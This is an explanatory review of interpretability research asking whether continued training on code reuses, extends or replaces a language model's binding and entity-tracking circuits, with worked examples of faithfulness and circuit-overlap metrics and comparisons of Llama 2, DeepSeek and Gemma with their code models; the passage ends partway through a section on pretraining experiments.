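# Does continued training on code reuse a language model's natural-language circuits or build new ones?

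## What it would mean to reuse a circuit or to build a new one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Many of the models that programmers use began as general models of this kind. A developer takes a finished general model, the *base model*, and trains it further with the same next-token objective on a large dataset of mostly programs. That step is *continued training*, and its product is a *code model*. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2 this way. *Fine-tuning* here means further training on a smaller dataset, often of instructions paired with answers. Usage in the literature is looser, and *Code Llama* (2023) uses "fine-tuning" for a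 step that counts here as continued training.

Predicting code and predicting prose both require a model to track information that changes. A model needs the current value of `x` to predict what a short script prints, just as it needs the current contents of a box to finish a sentence about what the box contains. Base models can already do a fair amount of this tracking in prose. Continued training on code might reuse the circuits behind that ability unchanged, add new parts to them, or replace them, and any of these could change how the model handles ordinary text.

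### Heads, the residual stream and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Because layers add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer cancels it.

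A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the final "to", the stream initially holds little more than that word. By the last layer, it must hold enough information to predict "Mary". That information can only come from earlier positions, and *attention heads* bring it. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, reads a small part of the stream at those positions, mixes what it reads according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The head computes where to look separately from what to copy. The model also has MLP layers, which process each position by itself.

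Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) are mainly responsible for the prediction. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a few "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end. A *circuit* is a small set of components, like these heads, that together produce one behaviour.

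Researchers test a circuit by interfering with it. In *ablation*, they switch a component off. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, since later layers may rely on its usual output. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Ablation can still make an important head look minor, because other heads may compensate for its loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that such backup heads compensate for about 70% of the lost effect.

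*Activation patching* replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are stored. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's output replaced by the stored one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. If the stored run had used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same operation would have located the components that carry the language of the prompt. Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. Copying values from a successful run into a failing one tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying them the other way tests whether the answer depends on it. A head can be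 enough to restore the answer without being necessary for it if a backup can take over its role.

### Binding and entity tracking

*Binding* means linking a name to its value, or an entity to its attribute, within the current text. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) give the example "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To answer where Bob lives, the model has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France. It may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this text, so the model has to hold it in its activations rather than its weights.

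*Entity tracking* adds change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, treat binding as its prerequisite, concerned with static states, and study prompts in which operations put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. Matched prompts make the difference plain:

| | English prompt and answer | Python prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change of state | The apple is in Box C. The book is in Box F. Box C contains the → *apple* | `x = 3; y = 5; print(x)` → *3* |
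| Change of state | The apple is in Box C. The book is in Box F. Remove the apple from Box C. Put the watch into Box C. Box C contains the → *watch* | `x = 3; y = 5; x = 8; print(x)` → *8* |

The match is imperfect because assignment in Python replaces the old value, but putting a watch into a box leaves the apple there. The English version therefore needs two operations where Python needs one. The update is `x = 8` because `x = x + 1` would also test addition. Any of these details could make the circuits for two such prompts differ for reasons unrelated to whether the prompt is code or prose.

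Papers also use terms differently. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) use "entity tracking" for the behaviour they studied in the general model LLaMA-7B. But nothing moves in their sentences about boxes, so by the definitions above they traced a binding circuit.

### Three outcomes and three questions

Suppose a base model has a circuit for box sentences, and continued training makes the model good at handling variables in Python. Under *reuse*, the code model handles variables with the old circuit. Under *extension*, it still uses the old circuit but needs new parts, added during training, to reach its full performance. Under *separate machinery*, it uses a different circuit, either for code alone, while the old one still handles prose, or for both.

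Whether a case counts as reuse depends on what one compares. Papers often merge three questions: whether the components are the same, whether the algorithm is the same, and whether the same component works better than before. But Prakash and colleagues are careful to take these one at a time.

Different components can run the same algorithm. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared how vision-language models do a task such as counting when the objects come as an image and when they come as a written list. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components. Yet the researchers could swap the part that processes the question, or the part that produces the answer, between circuits with little loss. Only the parts that process the image or the list could not be swapped this way. Counting shared components would have missed that much of the computation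 was interchangeable. The same component can also do different jobs in different circuits. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence, helped detect the duplicated name.

After further training, the same heads can follow the same steps more accurately, either because their own weights have changed or because earlier layers pass them a cleaner signal. Prakash and colleagues devised a test for this called cross-model activation patching, which runs the base and tuned models on the same prompt and copies a head's output from the tuned model into the base model. If the base model's accuracy rises, the improvement comes from that head or from somewhere upstream of it. The method assumes that both models encode information in compatible ways, which is plausible but not guaranteed when one model descends from the other.

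### What each outcome predicts

The commonest measure of whether an old circuit still does the work is *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces when the rest is switched off. Prakash and colleagues write it as

faithfulness = F(Cir) / F(M),

where F(M) is the accuracy of the whole model and F(Cir) its accuracy after mean ablation of every head outside the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues score the model by the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong answer, and subtract from both the numerator and the denominator what remains when every component is ablated.

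In a made-up example, a base model answers 60% of box questions correctly, and its circuit alone also gets 60%, so the circuit's faithfulness, the ratio of the two scores, is 1.0. After continued training, the full model gets 90%, and the same heads, with their new weights, get 72% on their own. Faithfulness has dropped to 0.80, even though the old heads have improved by 12 points. If guessing gets 14%, subtracting that from both scores gives 58/76, or 0.76. A fall in faithfulness therefore means that the old circuit accounts for a smaller share of the model's accuracy, not necessarily that the circuit has gotten worse.

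Together with ablation and patching, faithfulness gives each outcome a signature:

| Test in the code model | Reuse | Extension | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the old circuit | Close to 1 | Well above a random circuit of equal size, but short of 1 | Close to a random circuit |
| Ablate the old circuit, test on code | Large loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Ablate the old circuit, test on prose | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss if prose still runs on it, little if the new circuit serves prose too |
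| Patch the old circuit's heads from a prose prompt into a code prompt | The answer follows the prose prompt | It follows, at the old heads at least | No orderly effect |

As an example of the last row, suppose certain heads carry the message "the answer is the second item listed". Researchers could copy their output from a box sentence that asks about the second box into a Python prompt that asks for the first variable. If code and prose share those heads and that message, the model should print the second variable's value. Patching the whole residual stream is a weaker test of shared heads, because different heads might write the same message into the stream. If that patch worked, it would support a common algorithm but not show whether the components are the same.

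Ablation results are the easiest evidence to misread. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablated each task's circuit and tested the models on that task and the others. With circuits made of whole heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different discovery method. Much of the overlap between circuits was in MLP blocks, so circuits made only of heads may be more specific. Still, a large drop in accuracy on both code and prose is weak evidence for a shared circuit unless the same ablation leaves accuracy on some unrelated task intact.

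Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how they are measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such score, including what value replaces the ablated output and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. Small changes in these choices considerably changed the scores of published circuits. A fair comparison between a base model and its code model must therefore use the same choices for both, and a score of 0.9 in one paper and 0.7 in another may not reflect a real difference in faithfulness.

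### Counting shared heads

Researchers also compare circuits directly, by *circuit overlap*. Two formulas are in common use. For circuits A and B,

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

overlap coefficient = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union, divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit.

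Suppose a model has 1,024 heads. Its old circuit has 60 heads, the circuit found after continued training has 120, and the two share 54. The union holds 60 + 120 − 54 = 126 heads, so the Jaccard overlap is 54/126 = 0.43. The overlap coefficient, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit, is 54/60 = 0.90. An author who reports 0.43 might conclude that continued training replaced most of the circuit, while one who reports 0.90 might conclude that it preserved nearly all of it.

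Both numbers are correct, but the two measures treat growth differently. Jaccard overlap falls when the new circuit adds heads. With circuits of 60 and 120 heads, it could not exceed 0.50 even if every old head had survived. It also gives the same 0.43 for two circuits of 60 heads that share only 36, where 24 old heads have dropped out and the overlap coefficient is 0.60. The overlap coefficient ignores growth, so it can be high simply because one circuit is large. A random set of 900 heads would contain about 88% of any smaller circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports both measures for the circuits behind three related operations (reverse, swap and shift). Jaccard overlap is 0.36 to 0.42 and the overlap coefficient is around 0.60, which is roughly how the two measures would compare for circuits of similar size.

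Two random circuits of 60 and 120 heads in this model would share 60 × 120 / 1,024, or about 7 heads, give or take two or three, so 54 shared heads is far more than chance would produce. But the expected overlap rises to 14 if both circuits draw only on the same 16 layers, so a realistic baseline has to account for the layers the heads are in. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind two other behaviours, does this by shuffling heads layer by layer.

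The measured overlap between circuits also depends on how they are found. In Li and Subramani's experiments, two discovery methods applied to the same model and task produced component circuits with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while a single method applied to two different tasks produced an overlap of 0.56. *K-MSHC* (2025), which compares grammar and arithmetic tasks in a Gemma model, found about 20% overlap with a lenient cut-off for including heads and minimal overlap with a strict one. Results can vary even when the method is fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly extracted circuits for one copying task and got different edges, though the circuits did the same job. They recommend running each circuit on every condition before interpreting a structural difference. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such differences.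 Under its stated assumptions, two sets of connections with little overlap can both pass as faithful circuits for the same task if they contribute almost equally to the output.

The invented case looks like extension, with 54 old heads kept, 6 lost and 66 added. Confirming this would require running the old 60 heads alone in the code model, ablating the 66 added heads on code and on prose, and repeating the search in the base model to see how much its circuit varies between runs.

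### The base model has usually seen code

The term "natural-language circuit" suggests a circuit that a model learned from prose, but researchers can observe only that a circuit operates on prose. The model may have learned it partly from code, because most base models have already trained on programs. *Code Llama* calls code a standard part of the training data of general models and lists PaLM, Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Llama as examples. According to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025), the original Llama's training data included GitHub and StackExchange, and Meta has not disclosed the mix for Llama 2, the base of Code Llama. Even a base model trained without code repositories may have seen code, because web pages also contain it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model Mellum2 gathered part of their code from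 such pages in Common Crawl, the public archive of the web. A base model that trains on an unfiltered crawl takes in these pages too.

If a code model handles Python variables with the heads that its base model used for boxes, those heads may have formed on prose and then adapted to code. They may just as well have formed on code and later been used for prose, or formed on both together. A finding of reuse might also mean only that the base model had already learned what it needed for code, so continued training had little to add. In a model that had never seen code, the same experiment could show that training extended the existing circuits or built separate ones.

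Comparing a base model with the code model trained from it shows only what the *additional* code changed. To find out where a shared circuit came from, experimenters need to control how much code the model sees from the start of pretraining.

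## Released code models compared with the general models they came from

The idea that code teaches language models to track entities came from a comparison between two generations of OpenAI's models. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) generated short English texts about seven boxes. Each text listed the contents of the boxes, with up to three objects in each, and then described up to twelve operations that put objects into boxes, took them out or moved them. They asked the models for the contents of each box after each operation, and counted an answer as correct only if it named every object in the box and nothing else.

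GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated a box's starting contents when asked what it held after a series of operations. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat random guessing, and it still gave the right contents more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Its accuracy fell only a little when the worked examples in the prompt used different words from the test.

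The GPT-3.5 models had trained on code as well as text, but OpenAI had also tuned text-davinci-003 with human feedback, so either could explain its better performance. To separate the two explanations, Kim and Schuster compared three models from each generation. All three GPT-3.5 models did better than all three GPT-3 models, even though one of the GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002, had received no human feedback and two of the GPT-3 models had been tuned on human demonstrations. Better performance was therefore associated with training on code rather than with human feedback.

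The test was limited because OpenAI disclosed little about how it made these closed models, and the size of the GPT-3.5 models is unknown. The GPT-3.5 models may have differed from GPT-3 in size, amount of training text or training method, and any of these differences could have produced the same pattern. Kim and Schuster also caution that some other skill, such as interpreting sentences compositionally, might explain the scores.

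In a side experiment, they fine-tuned T5, a smaller model pretrained mostly on text, to do the box task, and it became nearly perfect on new texts of the same kind. When the same network started from random weights, it learned little more than to answer that the box was empty. So pretraining had given T5 something that fine-tuning could build on, even though models of its type failed the task before fine-tuning. The experiment could not show what that was.

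### Which code models descend from which base models

A better test needs open models with a known ancestry. Three pairs meet that condition, and a fourth may.

| Base model | Code model | Tokens of continued training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 34B | Code Llama, same sizes | 500 billion | 85% code, 8% text about code, 7% other text |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 70B | 1 trillion | Same |
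| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma 7B | 500 billion | 80% code, 20% natural language |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 7B | 2 trillion | 70% code, 10% Markdown and StackExchange, 7% text about code, 7% text about mathematics, 6% Chinese and English text |

*Code Llama* reports that Llama 2 had already trained on 80 billion tokens of code, about 4% of its 2 trillion training tokens. The 7B and 13B Code Llama models then trained on roughly 425 billion more, over five times as much. *Gemma* (2024) describes Google's base models as "for text and code", and the figures in *CodeGemma* (2024) imply that the 7B model trained on about 400 billion further tokens of code.

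The models in each pair also differ in more than their training data. Meta trained Code Llama 7B, 13B and 70B partly on *infilling*, which cuts a document into three pieces, moves the middle piece to the end and has the model predict it there. Google did the same with CodeGemma. Meta then trained Code Llama on sequences of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. To handle the longer sequences, it changed the frequencies the model uses to encode token positions. Attention heads use those encodings to select which tokens to attend to, so this step could alter heads for reasons unrelated to code. Infilling seems fairly harmless by comparison. It lowered the average score on two coding benchmarks by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 1.1 points for the 13B model, though Meta did not check its effect on entity tracking.

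*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models of 1.3B, 6.7B and 33B parameters trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code. It also describes a 7B model, v1.5, that continued from DeepSeek LLM 7B on 2 trillion tokens. (The paper's conclusion gives "2 billion" for this run, evidently a slip.) Only v1.5 belongs in a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B is easy to confuse with it because of its similar size and name, but had no earlier circuits to reuse. The continued training for v1.5 used next-token prediction alone, without infilling, which makes it the cleanest match to continued training as defined here.

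Accounts differ on whether Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder from scratch or continued from Qwen2.5. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) gives token counts of 5.5 trillion for the coder and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, which would be consistent with either account. Until someone settles this from Alibaba's own documents, differences between the two models are hard to interpret.

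Starting from a base model helps with learning code. Meta trained a second 7B model from scratch on Code Llama's data mix, and its final loss (the training measure of prediction error) only matched what *Code Llama* 7B had reached about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier. What carried over from Llama 2 might have been circuits for binding, general knowledge of English, or simply the 80 billion tokens of code it had already trained on.

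### The box task on matched pairs

Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, ran the box task on all three families. Each prompt gave two worked examples, then described seven boxes and between 1 and 12 operations. Smaller models often strayed from the required answer format, so the researchers restricted the models' output to the pattern "Box 0 contains ..., Box 1 contains ..." and so on. This restriction raised Llama 2 70B's overall score from 55% to 62%, about as much as continued training on code added at that size. It also prevented code models from scoring higher just because they followed the format better.

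They split the results by how many operations had touched the box in question. With none, the model only has to copy the box's original contents and ignore what happened elsewhere. The original LLaMA 7B shows why the split is needed. It answered 97.9% of those questions correctly and 0.7% of the questions about a box that one operation had changed. Its overall score, 28.7%, beat the 21.1% of random guessing although it was hardly tracking anything. (It got 10.5% with two operations, perhaps because a second operation can undo the first and so make the copied answer correct again.)

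The random baseline is strong because it picks zero to three objects from those the text has already mentioned in the same clause as the box. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each base model and then for its code model. The last column, calculated from the published totals, covers every question about a box that at least one operation had acted on.

| | No operations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 or more |
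|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.0 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 12.3 | 4.3 → 8.0 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama | 77.1 → 95.7 | 25.2 → 60.8 | 16.0 → 32.9 | 12.8 → 25.4 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama | 99.0 → 99.4 | 71.9 → 76.6 | 43.7 → 54.2 | 31.2 → 47.3 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B → Coder-v1.5 | 71.8 → 97.2 | 8.4 → 57.5 | 7.3 → 33.6 | 4.6 → 24.0 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
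| Gemma 7B → CodeGemma | 95.8 → 91.3 | 45.8 → 53.8 | 14.0 → 21.7 | 8.6 → 13.7 | 24.0 → 30.2 |

The test set has 1,410 questions about boxes with one operation but only 29 with seven, so the scores for long sequences are noisy.

Kim and colleagues conclude that additional code training "leads to consistent improvements across model families and sizes". The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies widely. The DeepSeek and Llama 2 13B pairs improved greatly, while CodeGemma gained about six points and Code Llama 7B stayed below the random baseline on changed boxes.

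Kim and colleagues suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter. The evidence for size is fairly good, because Meta trained the 7B and 13B versions of Code Llama on the same number of tokens with nearly the same recipe, and only the 13B version improved much. The evidence for the amount of code comes mostly from DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, which trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens of code, compared with 425 billion for Code Llama 7B. But the two models started from different base models and trained on different mixes, and only Code Llama trained on infilling and long sequences. Code Llama 70B doesn't separate the two explanations, because it was both larger and trained for twice as long.

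Questions about untouched boxes require only binding, and continued training raised accuracy on them by 19 to 25 points in three of the five pairs. So in smaller models, some of the apparent improvement in entity tracking may come from better binding or from better handling of a long, repetitive list. Llama 2 70B, by contrast, already answered 99% of these questions correctly, and its gain from code grew with the number of operations, from 5 points with one operation to 16 with three and 19 with four. This is the study's best evidence that training on code improved the tracking of changes itself.

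### Mathematics and chat tuning as controls

If code helps because it is structured, mathematics might help too. Kim and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which the second had additional training on mathematics. FLoat, the arithmetic-tuned version of LLaMA 7B in which Prakash and colleagues had found improved binding, gained very little over LLaMA 7B in this comparison. OpenMathMistral, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 1.8 million synthetic solutions to mathematics problems, did worse than Mistral on most questions and scored 38% overall against Mistral's 46%. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9% on changed boxes, against 45.5% for Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math scored about three points higher than DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5.

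This is a weak control, and the researchers give most of the reasons themselves. OpenMathMistral's dataset has about a hundredth as many tokens as Code Llama's. DeepSeek-Math trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematics, but it had already trained on code, as had Llemma. Every model trained on mathematics outside the instruction format had trained on code first, so the study cannot show whether continuing from a general base on a large amount of ordinary mathematical text would have worked as well as code.

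The other control was *alignment tuning*, which covers the various kinds of fine-tuning that make a model useful in conversation. Kim and colleagues call its benefit inconsistent, because code models sometimes lost accuracy from it. The base models, though, all gained. These are the percentages of correct answers about boxes that at least one operation had touched, again worked out from the published totals:

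| Base model | Base | Base + alignment tuning | Code model | Code model + alignment tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8 | 24.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9 | 24.2 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.5 | 18.9 | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.0 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 39.4 |

Alignment tuning raised Llama 2 7B's score far more than 500 billion tokens of mostly code did, and it raised Gemma 7B's score slightly more than code training did. Alignment tuning is usually much shorter than continued training (Meta used about 5 billion tokens for the 7B to 34B versions of Code Llama - Instruct), so it seems unlikely to have built an elaborate tracking mechanism from nothing. More plausibly, these small base models could already do some of the tracking, but it did not show in their answers to this kind of prompt. If so, the same might explain part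 of the gain from code in the other pairs. It cannot explain all of that gain, however, because code added several times as many points as alignment tuning did for Llama 2 13B and DeepSeek 7B.

Code Llama 70B - Instruct has the best score in the study, 64.9%. According to *Code Llama*, Meta tuned it from Code Llama - Python 70B, a variant trained further on mostly Python. Kim and colleagues treat it as a tuned version of Code Llama 70B, so the last step in that row combines more training on code with alignment tuning.

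### Stories instead of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that the box task, which requires tracking the contents of seven numbered boxes, is closer to executing a program than to understanding a text. Training on code may therefore help with this task more than with entity tracking in general.

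They wrote templates for short stories in which, for example, someone tidies a room and moves a key from a basket to a box. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects across four places. They tested 48 people on the first four levels, giving them up to 40 seconds to read and 15 to answer. They also tested two families of language models with public training data, Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion), and two larger models for reference.

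In the explicit version of the task, the person or model had to name the object's final place. In the implicit version, people chose between two endings, and Drożdż and Heilbron checked which ending each model gave the higher probability. People scored 75% on the explicit version and 79% on the implicit one. Pythia's accuracy on the implicit version rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of Code Llama 13B. Pythia had trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly natural language. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd items ("justice" in a drawer) changed accuracy by no more than three points.

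The result is less contradictory than it seems, because guessing gets 50% on the implicit version, whereas a correct answer on the box task requires the full contents of a box. Pythia scored at or below chance on the explicit version, where a model must produce the answer itself. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's explicit accuracy by up to 52 points without improving its implicit accuracy, which fits the suspicion that alignment tuning mostly helped the small base models in the box task express what they could already do.

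The implicit version may also be easier than it looks. In one of the printed examples, Dora puts a photo into a bag. In the right ending she later takes it out of the bag, and in the wrong one she takes it out of a drawer, which the story has not mentioned. Some of the examples at higher complexity have the same flaw. A model could often pick the right ending by choosing the place already mentioned. The invented words do not prevent this, since they replace the objects but not the places. In other examples the wrong ending names the object's earlier location, so the model has to track the move. Breaking down accuracy by type of wrong ending would show how much of Pythia's 410-million result depends on tracking.

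Even a clean result would not settle the role of code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include code. Their experiment does show that a model can do well on some tests of entity tracking without the hundreds of billions of extra code tokens that the Code Llama models had, but it doesn't show whether a model could do so with no code at all. Running the same stories on Llama 2 and Code Llama would at least test their conjecture directly. If the two models scored similarly on the stories but very differently on the boxes, code would be helping mainly with the program-like format.

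### From a better score to a circuit

The paired comparisons show that continued training on mostly code changes behaviour on an English task, sometimes by a lot, but they give very little evidence of how. The rise from 17.9% for Llama 2 13B to 40.4% for Code Llama 13B could come from reusing existing circuits, extending them or building separate ones. A score that barely changes, as with Llama 2 7B, doesn't imply that the circuits stayed the same, since a model can change a great deal internally and still fail the task.

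Splitting the results by number of operations slightly narrows down where to look, but doesn't show what changed there. A gain on boxes that no operation touched suggests looking at the binding circuit, and a gain that grows with the number of operations suggests looking at whatever updates the state.

The released pairs are useful for that search because researchers can compare a code model with its base model head by head and patch activations between them. DeepSeek LLM 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 look like the most promising pair, because their behaviour differs by a very large amount and infilling training can't account for the difference. Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B differ nearly as much, but a comparison of their heads would have to account for Code Llama's altered position encodings.

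Some of Code Llama 13B's improvement over Llama 2 13B may have come simply from training on more text, whether or not it was code. Code Llama 13B was trained on 500 billion more tokens, an increase of a quarter, and no released counterpart was trained on the same number of extra tokens of prose. Ruling this out requires training models on the same total number of tokens and varying only how many of them are code.

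## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of code

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained a series of models from random weights with the same architecture and settings, varying the mixture of code and prose. They object to comparing released pairs of models because the two differ in total tokens and because code is either present or absent, so the comparison cannot show whether a moderate amount of code helps and a large amount hurts.

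A controlled series needs a separate model for every mixture, which keeps the models small. Petty and colleagues' models have about 374 million parameters, roughly one thirty-fifth as many as Llama 2 13B, so abilities that appear only in larger models will not show up in the results.

### Replacing prose or adding to it

Petty and colleagues mixed English web text from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, with public code from GitHub. They write *m* for the share of code, so that

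N_code = m · N_total and N_lang = (1 − m) · N_total,

and they vary *m* in two ways. In the *competitive* design, every model trains on 132 billion tokens, and code takes the place of prose as *m* rises from 0 to 90%. In the *additive* design, every model trains on 132 billion tokens of prose, and the code comes on top, so N_total = N_lang / (1 − m).

| Share of code | Competitive: billions of tokens | Additive: billions of tokens |
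|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 prose | 132 prose |
| 50% | 66 prose + 66 code | 132 prose + 132 code |
| 90% | 13 prose + 119 code | (not run) |

Both designs change something besides the amount of code. In the competitive design, a model with more code has seen less prose, so a worse score on an English task may come from the missing prose. In the additive design, a model with more code has trained for longer, so a better score may come from the extra training. To control for this, Petty and colleagues also trained prose-only models on the same total number of tokens. If a code model beats the prose-only model trained on as many tokens, code has contributed something that more web text did not. They trained every mixture five times, from different random starting weights.

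The 0% model has probably seen a little code, because the filters that clean C4 are imperfect. GitHub files also contain English in their comments, so the code and prose data overlap.

### Gains on structured output, losses on English

Three of the tests, COGS, COGS-vf and English Passivization, required some fine-tuning first. In COGS, a model turns an English sentence into a logical formula. COGS-vf has the same sentences with a simpler formula. For example, the answer for "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" is `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. In English Passivization, the model rewrites an active sentence in the passive. The test sentences in all three combine familiar pieces in unfamiliar ways. In COGS and COGS-vf, the lexical cases put a known word in a new position, and the structural cases do the same with a known construction. For example, a prepositional phrase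 may be attached to the subject when the training examples attached it only to objects. Petty and colleagues also ran BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about code and giving the models no worked examples.

For each task, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. The table gives each slope as the predicted change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no code to all code. The additive runs stop at 50% code, so the change across those models is about half the figure shown.

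| Task | Competitive | Additive | Additive, prose-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, structural | +14.7 | +16.5 | −4.8 |
| COGS, structural | +0.9 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| COGS, lexical | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| English Passivization | −41.6 | −26.3 | −19.3 |
| Arithmetic, 1 digit | +6.2 | +17.2 | – |
| Arithmetic, 5 digits | +12.1 | +39.7 | – |
| Common Morpheme | −9.3 | −4.9 | – |
| General Knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 | – |
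| Fantasy Reasoning | −4.7 | −6.2 | – |
| Implicatures | −1.3 | +0.6 | – |

Code helped most clearly on COGS-vf. At 50% code in the additive design, fitted accuracy on the structural cases was about 24% for the code models and about 15% for the prose-only models. On the lexical cases of COGS, extra prose helped almost as much as extra code. Accuracy on the structural cases of COGS stayed around 1% whatever the mixture.

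Passivization, by contrast, got worse. The fitted lines at 50% give about 64% for the additive code models and 82% for the prose-only models. Some of the decline is unrelated to code, since the prose-only models also got worse with longer training.

Arithmetic gains were larger for longer numbers. In the competitive design, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, a pattern that a linear fit cannot capture. The slopes in the additive design are much steeper, but the published regressions include no prose-only figures for arithmetic, so some of the improvement there may come from longer training.

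The losses on language and knowledge tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The lines for Fantasy Reasoning and Implicatures, both yes-or-no tasks, start at 55% and 52%, which is so close to guessing that the results show little about how code affects the abilities being tested. Petty and colleagues also list Implicatures among the tasks that code harms, although their slopes for it are close to zero and have opposite signs in the two designs.

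The published R² values also look odd. R² is normally the share of variation that a fitted line explains, but it is given as 0.997 for Implicatures in the additive design, where the line is almost flat, and about 0.9 for arithmetic in the competitive design, where accuracy rises and then falls. These values would make more sense as the share left unexplained. If so, in the competitive design, the share of code accounts for about 59% of the variation on the structural cases of COGS-vf but only about 10% in arithmetic.

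To see whether code helps in general, they shuffled the code shares within each BigBench task, refitted the lines, and compared the resulting slopes with the real ones. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the real slopes were more spread out (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but their average was not significantly different. These tests support the claim that code helped some tasks considerably and made performance more uneven across tasks, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that "in aggregate, training on code tends to improve performance".

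### Two earlier experiments

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared models from the Chinese PanGu family. They took two existing models trained on text, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and trained CodePanGu 2.6B from scratch on about 100 GB of text and 50 GB of Python. The percentages of correct answers on their four general reasoning tasks were:

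| Task | PanGu 2.6B | PanGu 13B | CodePanGu 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial exam | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

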